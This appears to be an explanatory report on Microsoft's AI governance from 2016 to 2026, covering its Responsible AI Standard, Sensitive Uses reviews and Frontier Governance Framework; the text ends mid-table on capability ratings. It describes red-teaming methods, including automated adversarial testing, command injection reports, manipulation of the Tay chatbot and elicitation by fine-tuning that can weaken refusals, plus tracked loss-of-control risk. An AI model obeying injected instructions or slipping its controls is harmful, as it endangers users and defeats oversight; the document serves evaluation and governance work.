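# Microsoft's Responsible AI Governance and Its Readiness for Catastrophic AI Risk

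## How Microsoft's AI governance grew, 2016 to 2026

Microsoft's internal program for governing its work on artificial intelligence began around 2016 as an advisory committee. Over the next few years the company added a central office, a set of binding internal rules and a special review for products and deals that could do people serious harm. The program first dealt with systems that recognised faces, transcribed speech or imitated voices. In February 2025 Microsoft added the Frontier Governance Framework, a policy for the possibility that its most capable models could help someone make a biological weapon or disable critical infrastructure.

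Microsoft built its earlier AI governance processes around present-day harm, which AI in use already causes and people can observe and count. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) gives the example of speech-to-text software that made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones. A team can measure that gap, collect more recordings and measure again. Catastrophic risk is the chance of rare harm on a very large scale, such as a mass-casualty attack carried out with an AI model's help. A company has no record of past cases for this risk, so it must rely on tests and scenarios. The timing is relevant to whether processes built for present-day harm can also manage catastrophic risk, because most of Microsoft's were in place before the company had its own frontier model.

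### A committee, six principles and an office

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its exchanges with people on Twitter. Within days users got it to post hateful messages, and the company withdrew it and apologised. Until then, according to IT Pro's 2020 article *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, Microsoft had few internal procedures for such technology. About three months after Tay's release, Satya Nadella, the chief executive, published an essay in Slate on the values that developers should build into AI. Microsoft dates its program from that essay.

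Microsoft next formed Aether, short for "AI and ethics in engineering and research", a committee of experts from across the company. According to *Aether Committee*, a page on the website of Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, he and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded it in 2016. A later account from Microsoft gives 2017, though the company's 2020 fact sheet, *Our approach to responsible AI*, also gives 2016.

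The two dates probably mark different events, with the founders agreeing on Aether in 2016 and the committee starting work and becoming public in 2017. Microsoft announced the panel on 12 July 2017, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft launches new lab to explore multi-purpose AI, adds ethics panel* (2017). A few days later, Horvitz (2017), in *Faculty Summit 2017 focuses on technical breakthroughs and societal influences*, wrote of the panel's formation as recent news. His website also calls 2017 the committee's first year. Sources differ slightly on who the founders were. eWeek's *Windows chief leaving Microsoft in cloud AI focused reorganization*, from March 2018, credits Smith and Harry Shum, who then ran Microsoft's AI and research unit.

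Aether had access to the top of the company from the start, but it had no power to make or enforce rules. Its members came from every division, and Xconomy's *Microsoft Paints Picture of Helpful A.I., Deployed to Benefit Humans* says that Horvitz led the committee and reported directly to Nadella. Its working groups studied bias, reliability and safety, and how people interact with AI, among other topics, and made recommendations. In 2017, one group drew up criteria for spotting "sensitive" uses of AI. These became the basis of the Sensitive Uses review, the extra scrutiny that Microsoft gives to AI products or deals that could seriously harm individuals or their rights. The group took new or hard cases to the full committee, which took unsettled questions to senior leadership, often with several options and the tradeoffs of each.

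The committee also helped draft the six principles published in January 2018 in Microsoft's *The Future Computed*: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. None of the six explicitly covers weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a machine, but they are broad enough to be interpreted as including such risks. In 2023, for example, Smith called accountability the bedrock of the other five and took it to mean that AI must always remain under human control.

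In 2019 Microsoft created the Office of Responsible AI, a central team, to set company-wide AI rules and roles, prepare staff and customers to follow them, and work on public policy. (IT Pro gives the year as 2018, but Microsoft's own accounts consistently give 2019.) The Office also took over the Sensitive Uses review, which Aether had run since 2018. Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, has led the Office since July 2019. She described it to IT Pro as the "governance complement" to Aether's advisory function.

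The Office wrote the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal requirements for teams that build or deploy AI, with help from Aether's experts. Microsoft released the first version internally in the autumn of 2019. According to Microsoft (2021), 10 engineering groups and two customer-facing teams then tried it. They liked its examples of how problems arise, but struggled with its open-ended wording and asked for more concrete requirements. Microsoft previewed a second version to staff in early 2021 and published the finished text in 2022. Aether, the Office, the Standard and the Sensitive Uses review, together called the earlier program here, were all running by 2022.

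The 2021 account also lists an engineering group, Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering (RAISE), which built tools to help product teams comply. The group is unrelated to New York's RAISE Act, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, a state law on frontier AI that appears in Microsoft's documents in 2026.

### Promises to governments

In late summer 2022, Microsoft staff began testing GPT-4, a large language model that another company, OpenAI, had built but not yet released. Aether commissioned a study of it, one of several in which experts from different teams spend weeks or months on a single new technology. In February 2023, Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine that ran partly on GPT-4. It also offered the model to business customers through its cloud.

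In the spring of 2023 the White House met leading AI companies and asked them for commitments on safety and security. Microsoft replied in May with *Governing AI*. The paper tied the company's pledges to the AI Risk Management Framework, guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had issued in January, and promised a yearly report on Microsoft's AI governance. Its proposals for others were a government agency to license the most capable models and "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure. In July Microsoft and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing AI systems before release, partly with outside experts.

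A year later, in May 2024, Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in connection with a summit in Seoul. These commitments, again voluntary, led to the framework. Each developer promised to publish a safety framework for its frontier models in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what any current model can do. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on severe risks: which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, what result would count as too dangerous, and what it will do in response.

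Microsoft met the deadline with the first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which covered three abilities: helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; helping with destructive cyberattacks; and advanced autonomy, which means doing expert-level work, including AI research, without a person's help. Microsoft would screen any model that it expected to reach the frontier, and any model whose initial training took more than 10^26 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the total used in training measures how much computing went into a model. A machine doing a billion billion operations per second would need about three years to reach 10^26. Microsoft called the link between computing and ability imperfect.

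A year later, in February 2026, Microsoft revised the framework and changed what triggers the screening. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the screening applies to any model covered by the frontier rules of laws such as the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. The revision also added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the tracked abilities. The framework, which began as a voluntary promise, had become partly a way of complying with the law, and Microsoft says in its change log that the new rules prompted the update.

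### From selling OpenAI's models to training its own

For most of this period, the most powerful AI in Microsoft's products belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI trained GPT-4, and Microsoft tested it, added safeguards and sold access to it. Microsoft also built its own models, but says it designed many of them for speed and efficiency rather than advanced abilities.

This limited what a frontier framework could do. Under the 2026 text, the policy governs "first party frontier model development", meaning models Microsoft develops itself. Another company's model comes under the screening rule if Microsoft retrains it using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. On that wording, a model that Microsoft resells largely unchanged would not be screened under the framework, however capable it was. It would still have to pass through the earlier program, as the new Bing did.

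In 2025 and 2026, Microsoft began to release its own line of models, called MAI, including a general-purpose reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. By August 2026, Ali Farhadi, who leads the company's Superintelligence team, was talking openly about building frontier models in-house and about a long-term mission of self-sufficiency in *Microsoft 2.5*, an interview with the journalist Mary Jo Foley (2026). Microsoft's framework had mostly described what the company would do if it trained frontier models. It now began to constrain work that the company was doing and had strong commercial reasons to finish.

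Meanwhile, Microsoft had been adding to the Standard. It wrote requirements for generative AI in 2023, then separate guidance in 2024 and 2025 on topics such as systems that remember their users and agents that operate a computer. In September 2026 it announced in *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) that it had rebuilt the entire Standard. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new version, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). The new Standard covers both present-day harm and catastrophic risk, and its requirements for frontier models should lead teams to the same expectations as the framework.

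### Who advises and who decides

Microsoft modeled the program's structure on its older work on privacy, security and accessibility. A central "hub" sets the rules, and "spokes" in the product and sales teams carry them out. Microsoft's lists of the hub's members vary. In 2021 the hub was Aether, the Office and the RAISE engineering group. A Microsoft training page lists the Senior Leadership Team, the Office and Aether. The chart in *Governing AI* runs from the board down through the Responsible AI Council to the Office, with research, policy and engineering below.

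Senior managers answer for the program through the Council, which Smith chairs with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. In a spring 2023 post, Microsoft said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. In the same post Crampton, who reported to Smith, confirmed that the company had closed what was left of another team, Ethics & Society, after moving some of its members into product groups. The closure affected seven people. By 2026 the Council was meeting every quarter, and its members were corporate vice presidents from all areas of the business.

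| Body | Advises or decides | Place in the company |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Oversees the program | Committee of the board of directors |
| Responsible AI Council | Oversees how divisions carry out the program | Smith and Scott lead it |
| Office of Responsible AI | Decides: writes the rules and sets conditions for sensitive uses | Crampton leads it and, as of 2023, reports to Smith |
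| Aether | Advises leadership, the Office and engineers | Expert committee; Horvitz reported to Nadella in 2017 |
| Responsible AI champions | Advise their own teams on applying the Standard | Staff inside product and sales groups |

Executives above the Office decide whether to deploy a frontier model that needs the framework's deeper testing. Staff send a recommendation and the test results, from before and after safeguards were added, to the "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance, who make the decision or delegate it. The framework does not name these officers, but Smith and Scott, who head the Council, are the most likely candidates. Crampton, as Chief Responsible AI Officer, reviews changes to the company's practices under the framework before they take effect. Outside experts may run some of the tests, but they have no vote on release under the framework.

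## How the Responsible AI Standard and the review of sensitive uses work

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard requires a team that wants to build an AI product to assess the product's likely effects before it writes much code. Microsoft published the Standard's second version in 2022, though AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, lists its copy as Microsoft (2024). Teams worked under that version, with later additions for generative AI, until Microsoft rewrote the Standard in 2026. The rewrite kept the broad sequence of assessing, sorting, testing, reviewing and monitoring a product.

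### From impact assessment to monitoring

Under version 2, the team filled in an impact assessment template from the Office of Responsible AI early, usually while still deciding what the product was for. For each intended use, the team described the problem and how the system would solve it. It also identified the people who would oversee the system or be affected by it, and recorded how predictable failures could harm them. Reviewers had to approve the assessment before development started. The team then updated the assessment at least once a year, whenever it added an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

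The assessment also checked whether the product met the definition of a Restricted Use or a Sensitive Use. For a Restricted Use, the team had to follow rules that the Office had written for that use. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the company added restricted uses to match the practices that the European Union's AI Act bans, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. For a Sensitive Use, the team had to report the product to the Office for review. Teams also had to consider "unsupported" uses. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a filing on the OECD's website, defines these as foreseeable uses that the system wasn't designed or evaluated for, or that Microsoft advises customers to avoid.

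Microsoft has since automated part of this sorting. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a short set of factual questions that any employee can answer, without special training, to assess a product's initial risk. Software then sends the team the requirements that fit its product, and Microsoft has added quality checks on the results. But if none of the questions covers a new kind of risk, an expert will hear of it only if somebody notices it another way.

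For seven of its goals, including those on fitness for purpose and human oversight, version 2 of the Standard then required the team to choose its own metrics, set "Responsible Release Criteria" (the results it wanted to see before launch), run the tests and document what it found. The Standard specified what to measure, but the team set nearly all the numbers.

Generative AI made this harder, because there is often no single correct answer to compare a chatbot's reply with. Microsoft built an automated test for generative products in which one AI model plays a hostile user and holds conversations with the product. Another model labels the product's replies according to policies written by human experts, and the system calculates the proportion that were harmful. Staff compare these labels with human ones and correct the method where the two disagree.

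Researchers at Microsoft's Sociotechnical Alignment Center, which studies how to measure AI behaviour, have found weaknesses in this general approach. Microsoft reports that they identified "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in the use of one AI system to judge another. Such tests can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety, so a low measured rate of harm should be backed by some evidence that the test measured the right thing.

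Microsoft also has an AI Red Team of specialists who work independently of the product teams and attack systems to find out how they fail. It ran 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. Thousands of generative AI products and features now go through review each year, so most must rely on testing by their own teams, using the Red Team's tools and guidance.

Before a generative product launches, experts from outside the team review its test results and safeguards and can add requirements. Under Version 2, missing a target did not automatically block release. If a product fell short on human oversight, for example, the team consulted the reviewers named in its impact assessment and wrote a plan for managing the gap until the team could close it. For a Sensitive Use, the team also had to consult the Office. If a Sensitive Use demanded more than the system's normal operating limits, the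 team ran a separate evaluation, and if the product failed, the Office decided how to proceed.

Version 2 also required the team to monitor the product after release. The team had to list every channel through which problems might surface, including system data, customer complaints and public comments, and set a procedure for each. If evidence showed that the product did not suit one of its intended uses, the team had to warn customers and withdraw that use, fix the problem, or discontinue the product.

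In 2025 the Microsoft Security Response Center, which Microsoft built to investigate reported faults in ordinary products, received over 11,000 submissions, and more than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. The most frequent subjects were malicious use; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and command injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a system. A report about weapons does not show that a model gave anyone useful help, and Microsoft classed 28% of the year's cases as "not a vulnerability".

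By 2024, Microsoft's AI incidents had moved away from what version 2 emphasised. Under version 2's goal on failures, teams had to predict mistakes such as false positives and false negatives, the typical errors of a system that classifies things. Every AI incident that Microsoft recorded in 2024 involved people trying to get around safeguards or misuse a product, and none came from a malfunction or ordinary use.

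### What triggers a Sensitive Uses review, and who decides

Eric Horvitz's website gives a full statement of the test. A proposed product or service is sensitive if its use or misuse has a significant probability of doing any of the following:

1. Causing significant physical or psychological injury to an individual.
2. Seriously harming someone's legal position or life opportunities. Legal position covers matters such as immigration status, guardianship and rights in the criminal justice system. Life opportunities include access to credit, education, work, healthcare, housing, insurance and welfare, and the terms on which people get them.
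3. Restricting or undermining someone's human rights, such as privacy, equal protection of the law, freedom from discrimination, and freedom of movement, expression and assembly.

Microsoft's examples are a workplace safety alarm for the first trigger, a system that sets priorities for access to healthcare for the second, and computer vision cameras in public spaces for the third.

The wording of the triggers varies. Horvitz's version requires a "significant probability" of harm, while Microsoft's May 2024 transparency report requires a review if the "reasonably foreseeable use or misuse" of a system could have one of these effects. A very unlikely disaster might fail the first test and pass the second. Under either wording, the triggers concern harm to an individual and do not distinguish between harm to one person and harm to a million. A model that could help someone make a weapon and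 a faulty factory alarm would both qualify for review under the injury trigger.

Reviewers have also applied the category to new abilities. Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and manages calendars in Microsoft's office software, was sent for review because it could act on a user's behalf. More than 30% of the cases between July 2025 and June 2026 involved agents, systems that operate a computer, or other kinds of autonomy in office work.

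Every employee must report possible sensitive uses. Responsible AI champions in product and sales groups help to spot them alongside their full-time roles, though Microsoft describes the champions' job as informing decision-makers "instead of policing". Reported cases go to the Office's Sensitive Uses team, whose members have backgrounds in fields such as engineering, cybersecurity, law and the social sciences. The team takes particularly high-impact cases to a Sensitive Uses Panel of specialists from research, policy and engineering. The Senior Leadership Team makes the final decision on the most sensitive, novel and significant matters. Aether used to hear the difficult cases itself but now has an advisory role.

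A review ends with requirements specific to the project, and these often go beyond the Standard. For example, the Sensitive Uses team reviewed Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The main worry was that it would invent findings, so the product team left the feature off by default and prevented drafts from being filed in a patient's record until the radiologist had reviewed and signed them. The team also had practising radiologists evaluate each release, and began with a preview in which over 100 radiologists used the tool for 40,000 reports.

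By the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether the drafts were accurate, because busy doctors may have accepted some without checking them. Microsoft presents the rate as a sign that the tool works well, but it also lists over-reliance as a frequent concern in its health reviews.

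Reviewers examine each case in detail, compare it with earlier cases and decisions, and write guidance for both the product team and the company. If similar cases keep arriving, the guidance can become general policy. In 2024 the team drafted early advice on audio systems, image editing and AI agents, and in 2025 the Office started an Emerging Technologies program to advise on new abilities before a formal policy exists. According to Horvitz's website, reviews have led Microsoft to decline or limit some deals with customers.

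Precedent makes decisions more consistent and saves reviewers from starting over with each case. It helps less when a risk is unlike any in past cases. The program then depends on someone recognising that the case is new, and on the judgment of the panel and senior leaders.

### The seventeen goals of version 2

Version 2 of the standard turned Microsoft's six principles into 17 goals, each with numbered requirements. Nine of the goals applied to every AI system: all five under accountability, all three under reliability and safety, and the one on telling people what a system can and cannot do. The other eight applied only to systems with certain uses or outputs, or to systems covered by another company policy.

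| Principle | Number of goals | What the goals cover |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 5 | Impact assessment; oversight of serious adverse impacts; fitness for purpose; data management; human oversight and control |
| Transparency | 3 | Making outputs understandable to people who base decisions on them; explaining abilities and limits; disclosing that AI is in use |
| Fairness | 3 | Similar quality of service for different groups; fair allocation of resources and opportunities; avoiding outputs that stereotype, demean or erase groups |
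| Reliability and safety | 3 | Safe operating conditions; failures and remedies; monitoring after release |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Compliance with Microsoft's privacy standard; compliance with its security policy |
| Inclusiveness | 1 | Compliance with Microsoft's accessibility standards |

The last three goals, on privacy, security and accessibility, were each a single sentence referring teams to older company rules. The security goal required teams to design secure AI systems but did not address whether a customer could use a system to attack somebody else.

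Requirement F1.4, part of the goal on quality of service, shows how the Standard worked in practice. A team first identified the demographic groups that might get worse results, including groups defined by a combination of factors. For each metric, F1.4 then required the team to document any minimum performance level the system should reach for all groups, and the largest difference between groups that the team would accept, in absolute or relative terms.

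Suppose a team building speech-to-text software sets a maximum error rate of 15% for any group and a maximum gap of 5 percentage points between groups. If the software makes errors on 6% of words for one group and 13% for another, it meets the first target but misses the second. The team must then reconsider its training data and design. If a gap remains, the product can still go on sale, but the team documents any factors that justify the gap, such as background noise, and publishes the difference for customers.

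The second requirement, RS2.3, dealt with failures that nobody had foreseen. It called for a plan in four parts:

- how the team would roll back the whole system, and how long that would take;
- how it would turn off individual features, and how long that would take;
- how it would update each model and release the new version everywhere, and how long that would take;
- how it would tell customers, partners and users about changes to the system, newly understood failures and the best ways of dealing with them.

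RS2.3 is useful against a wider range of dangers than F1.4 because it requires a team only to be able to react quickly, not to know in advance what might go wrong. But the response plan works only while Microsoft controls the system. The company cannot recall every copy of a model such as Fara-7B, a small computer-using model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download.

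### One service through every step: Custom Neural Voice

Custom Neural Voice is a Microsoft service that lets a customer create a synthetic version of a particular person's voice. The 2025 transparency report describes the limits on the service but not the assessment that led to them. However, version 2 of the standard shows what a team building such a service had to do.

The impact assessment for a synthetic voice service would start with its intended uses, such as a company's telephone line or an audiobook. The people affected would include the speaker, the customer and everyone who hears the voice. The obvious misuse is to fake statements the speaker never made. A convincing fake could cause the speaker psychological injury or violate their privacy, so the service plausibly meets two of the three triggers and belongs in a Sensitive Uses review.

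The clearest requirements come from the disclosure goal, which covers any system that generates audio someone could mistake for a real recording. The team had to identify who would hear the voice and design the service so that those listeners would know it was artificial. It also had to make sure that audio for use elsewhere was labeled as AI-generated. Because outside customers build on the service, the team had to give them a Transparency Note, a document that explains what a service can do, where it falls short and which uses need extra care.

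The team had to choose how to check whether listeners were informed, set a target and run the test before release. If the service might work less well for speakers of some ages or accents, the quality-of-service goal also applied, with the kind of targets described in F1.4.

Microsoft's limits on Custom Neural Voice mostly concern who may use it and for what. Only customers and partners approved by Microsoft may use it. For services in this restricted group, Microsoft may require customers to register each use or get it approved in advance. Customers may not use Custom Neural Voice to impersonate political figures in a way that could mislead the public. They must also follow Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services, which requires safeguards such as human oversight and forbids harmful uses.

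Once the service was running, the monitoring rules required the team to decide whether it could support any new use that customers found, and to evaluate the service again before adding that use. Customers may have to confirm that the information they gave to gain access is still correct. If something unforeseen went wrong, the team would use its plan for switching off features or withdrawing the system.

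The access limits probably prevent more misuse than the labels do. Microsoft acknowledged in 2024 that "no disclosure method is foolproof", and a scammer can play a recording over the phone without any label attached. Approving customers works because Microsoft runs the service and can refuse or remove a user. It does not protect against voices cloned with other companies' software.

Microsoft has published more about its review of Copilot Voice, a spoken version of its chatbot. In 2024 the product team wanted to use the audio abilities of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and went through a Sensitive Uses review. Internal and external red teams attacked the model and the finished product, with and without the added safeguards. The team then measured several risks, including whether the system could mimic a person's voice, and had people check the automated labels by reading or listening to the results.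 It also added a mechanism that blocks any speech that differs too much from the voices on offer.

Both products carried a risk of voice copying, but they needed different controls. Microsoft restricts who may use Custom Neural Voice because the product is designed to copy voices. Copilot Voice doesn't need that ability, so Microsoft could block copying and offer the product widely. Restricting access suits an ability with both legitimate and dangerous uses, provided that the company can tell which customers are likely to misuse it.

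### What the transparency reports count

Microsoft has published three annual transparency reports. Their case counts show a program with a fast-growing workload.

| Report | Period of the main figures | Sensitive Uses cases | Generative AI reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2023 | 300, and over 900 since 2019 | No total |
| 2025 | 2024 | No total; 77% involved generative AI | Over 1,300 |
| 2026 | July 2025 to June 2026 | Over 450, and over 1,900 since 2019 | Nearly 2,500 |

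The missing figure can be estimated from the running totals. If the first total runs to the end of 2023, the team received about 550 cases in the 18 months to June 2025, or some 370 a year. On that estimate, Sensitive Uses cases grew steadily from 300 a year to 450, while reviews of generative products almost doubled between 2024 and the year to June 2026. Cases may have grown more slowly because more of the new products were routine upgrades, or because the sorting process sent a smaller share of difficult products to the specialists, and the totals fit both explanations.

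Figures for staff are less complete. Microsoft counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI in the spring of 2023 and over 400 in its 2024 report. The number working on it full-time rose from 129 to more than 200. The company also had over 140 champions, more than 50 of whom had joined in 2023. These totals include researchers, engineers, policy staff and others, so they do not show how many people review cases.

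The governance chapters of the 2025 and 2026 reports describe the program's structure and training but give no comparable headcount. Microsoft reports that 99% of employees completed a conduct course that includes responsible AI, and that over 3,000 engineers attended workshops on the threats that AI agents face. The 2,500 reviews a year amount to about ten every working day, but an outsider cannot estimate how much attention each product gets without knowing how many reviewers share the work.

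Microsoft's 2025 and 2026 reports give case totals without outcomes. Microsoft does not disclose how many products reviewers rejected, changed or delayed, or how many reached the panel or senior leadership. It also does not say how often a team missed its own release criteria and launched anyway with a plan to close the gap. The unit is unclear too, because the 2026 report calls the same 450 items "submissions" in one place and "reviews" in another. The two reports describe in detail the Sensitive Uses reviews for Copilot Voice, Smart Impression, Copilot Cowork and Copilot Health, but Microsoft released all four products. The published figures are good evidence that many projects go through the process, but they offer little evidence of how strict it is.

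### What changed in 2026

Version 2 suited products with a fixed purpose. Developers of older machine-learning systems could usually assess one model, its training data and a defined use. Current products often combine several models with outside tools and data, retain information about users and take actions in sequence. Microsoft had been adding rules for such features one at a time. The 2026 Standard reorganises these rules along three lines.

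The first is Microsoft's role. A Developer Chapter covers technology that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for particular customers. A new Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its staff or offers through its own websites and products. Microsoft knows less about how these applications were built. Its team must study the developer's documentation, evaluate the risks of the planned use, and record the remaining risk and the reason for going ahead. It must also monitor the application and tell users about its limits. The deployment cannot proceed if the planned use falls into a restricted category. Copilot falls under the Developer Chapter even when it runs on another company's model, because Microsoft builds the application.

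The second line separates models, platform services and applications. One set of rules would fit all three badly, because the team at each layer can reduce risks that the others cannot easily reach. For MAI-Image-2, a model that turns text into pictures, the developers filtered violent and abusive material out of the training data. Staff on Foundry, the platform through which customers use the model, added filters for requests and images. The team behind Bing Image Creator, a consumer application, added instructions to steer the model and automated checks on finished pictures. The new Standard's first requirement for each layer is to "know" the technology, which means finding out whether it has abilities or uses that call for further assessment.

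Finally, the new Standard separates core requirements, which apply to everything in a layer, from scenario requirements, which apply in particular circumstances, such as work on frontier models or AI agents. One set of scenario requirements, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, covers chatbots that hold open-ended conversations and remember people between sessions. It requires teams to prevent these chatbots from behaving too much like a person and to set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. Microsoft can revise a set of scenario requirements without reopening the whole Standard. Its staff reviewed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws during the rewrite, so they had reason to expect frequent revisions.

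The 2026 report describes this structure but does not print the requirements, so readers cannot tell which rules became stricter or looser. The structure allows a kind of rule that fitted poorly into version 2, where the conditional goals applied because of a system's purpose, the people it affected or what it produced. A scenario requirement can apply because of what a model can do, whatever its developers intend. For example, Microsoft says it uses some of its most rigorous measures for systems with the most significant cyber capabilities. The Frontier Governance Framework remains a separate policy, though the requirements for frontier models are meant to agree with it.

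## How the Frontier Governance Framework works

The Frontier Governance Framework applies only to Microsoft's most capable models, while the Standard covers nearly everything the company builds with AI. Staff first run a leading indicator assessment, which screens a model on general benchmarks. If the model shows "frontier capabilities", they do a deeper capability assessment, testing for specific dangerous abilities and rating each one low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft may not release a model with a high or critical rating until safeguards have lowered that rating to medium or low.

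### Which models enter the process

In the February 2026 version, Microsoft relies on the compute thresholds in frontier laws, such as those of the European Union, California and New York, instead of setting its own for models it trains from scratch. The European threshold is the lowest of the three.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. This tier is the Act's closest equivalent to a frontier category, so it is presumably the one Microsoft means.

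According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer can contest the presumption by arguing that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Because Microsoft ties its screening to the law, these decisions could move a model into or out of the framework.

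California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the initial training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model) and reinforcement learning. A developer that uses 7 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would therefore exceed California's threshold, though the initial training alone would not. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses the same definition. Both laws reserve their heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, which Microsoft easily exceeds.

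The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and the 10^25 threshold already applies to any model that Microsoft offers in Europe. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm alert, reports that New York's governor signed the final text of the act on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Microsoft had cited the law in its framework a month before the signing.

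The rule that extends the framework to models fine-tuned with more than a third of their original training compute applies to both Microsoft's own models and other companies'. If the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, Microsoft could use up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning without triggering this rule, which is twice the amount at which European law presumes systemic risk in a model built from scratch. California's definition might still cover the fine-tuned model, but it is unclear from its wording whether one company's fine-tuning compute is added to another company's original training compute.

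If other developers have not disclosed their compute, Microsoft assumes 10^25, so screening starts at about 3.3 × 10^24. This makes the rule stricter for those developers' largest models than for models with published figures.

The European Commission's guidance uses the same fraction, a third of the original compute, to decide when a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's legal duties. The Commission describes this as a high threshold that exempts most companies that adapt models. It works less well as a test for danger, because fine-tuning with far less compute can teach a model a specialised skill or weaken its refusals.

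### The first screening

The leading indicator assessment measures six general abilities that Microsoft regards as precursors of dangerous ones:

- general reasoning;
- scientific and mathematical reasoning;
- reasoning over long texts;
- spatial understanding;
- autonomy, planning and the use of tools;
- advanced software engineering.

Staff may use a benchmark only if the best models typically score below 70% on it, because a test that every strong model passes cannot show which is stronger. The benchmark must also measure an underlying ability, such as mathematical reasoning, and not a commercial application, such as predicting financial markets, and it must have enough questions to average out the randomness in a model's answers. Under the 70% rule, staff must keep replacing benchmarks as models improve, which makes it harder to compare a new model with one they screened a year earlier.

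Staff run the screening during initial training, at the end of it, after the later training that shapes the model's behaviour, and before release. They then repeat it at least every six months, because new tools and further fine-tuning can make a released model more capable. The early runs let Microsoft stop and add safeguards before the model is finished.

Microsoft also prepares risk models for each tracked capability, with advice from outside experts. A risk model describes who might cause the harm, how they would do it and which technical obstacles stand in their way. These obstacles help staff rule out some scenarios early. For example, if an attack requires long unsupervised planning and the model fails after a few steps, staff can put that attack aside and focus on others.

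The framework does not specify what result triggers deeper testing. In the 2025 version, Microsoft defined "frontier capabilities" as a significant jump beyond the best existing performance in one of the six abilities, or better performance than the existing frontier in most of them. Under that definition, a model that only matched a competitor's best could skip the deeper assessment, even if the competitor's model was dangerous. The 2026 version keeps the phrase but drops the definition. Staff can now send a model that only matches its rivals for deeper testing, but the text does not require them to.

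General benchmarks may also miss specialised models. A model trained heavily on virology might give dangerous advice about viruses while scoring poorly on software engineering and spatial understanding. Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful early indicator available and plans to replace them with more direct tests as those tests improve.

### The deeper assessment

The deeper capability assessment has three parts. In the first, capability evaluation, staff attack the model and measure its performance to see whether it has any tracked capability at a high or critical level. They record their assumptions, methods and results, and any doubts about the test's validity. Microsoft also brings in qualified outsiders, some to test the model remotely and others only to review Microsoft's own tests. Internal experts who are independent of the model's developers decide when to bring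 them in.

The second part, capability elicitation, is meant to keep staff from underestimating the model. They may fine-tune it for the dangerous task, improve their prompts, connect it to tools or have several copies work together. Their effort should reflect the resources of the attackers in the risk model. For instance, they should assume more money and skill when evaluating the risk from a well-funded criminal group than from a lone amateur.

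In the third part, the holistic risk assessment, staff consider safeguards in the system around the model, obstacles in society and the model's marginal uplift, meaning how much it adds to what a person could already do with existing tools and information. Microsoft counts other companies' open-weight models, which anyone can download, among those existing tools.

The choice of baseline can change a model's rating. Suppose a new model helps a science graduate make a known toxin, but an open-weight model released six months earlier helps just as much. The new model adds almost nothing compared with the older one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Two of the policies it quotes use fixed baselines. OpenAI compares the help its models give novices with the help available from 2021 tools,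 and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. California's law excludes already public information only if people can get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

Microsoft's approach makes sense for a decision about one model, because withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already free to download. But if every developer reasons this way, each can release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, and no single release will appear to add much risk.

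### What the ratings mean

Staff rate the model on each tracked capability before considering safeguards. The thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy did not change between the two versions.

| Rating | CBRN weapons | Offensive cyberoperations | Advanced autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives no answer, or only information that is already public | Gathers public information but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Completes a few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour |
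| Medium | Gives an expert some help with a known threat | Helps a low-skilled attacker with simple phishing, spoofing or social engineering by automating parts of the planning | Completes software tasks worth a few hours of human work, but needs a person to deal with complex errors |
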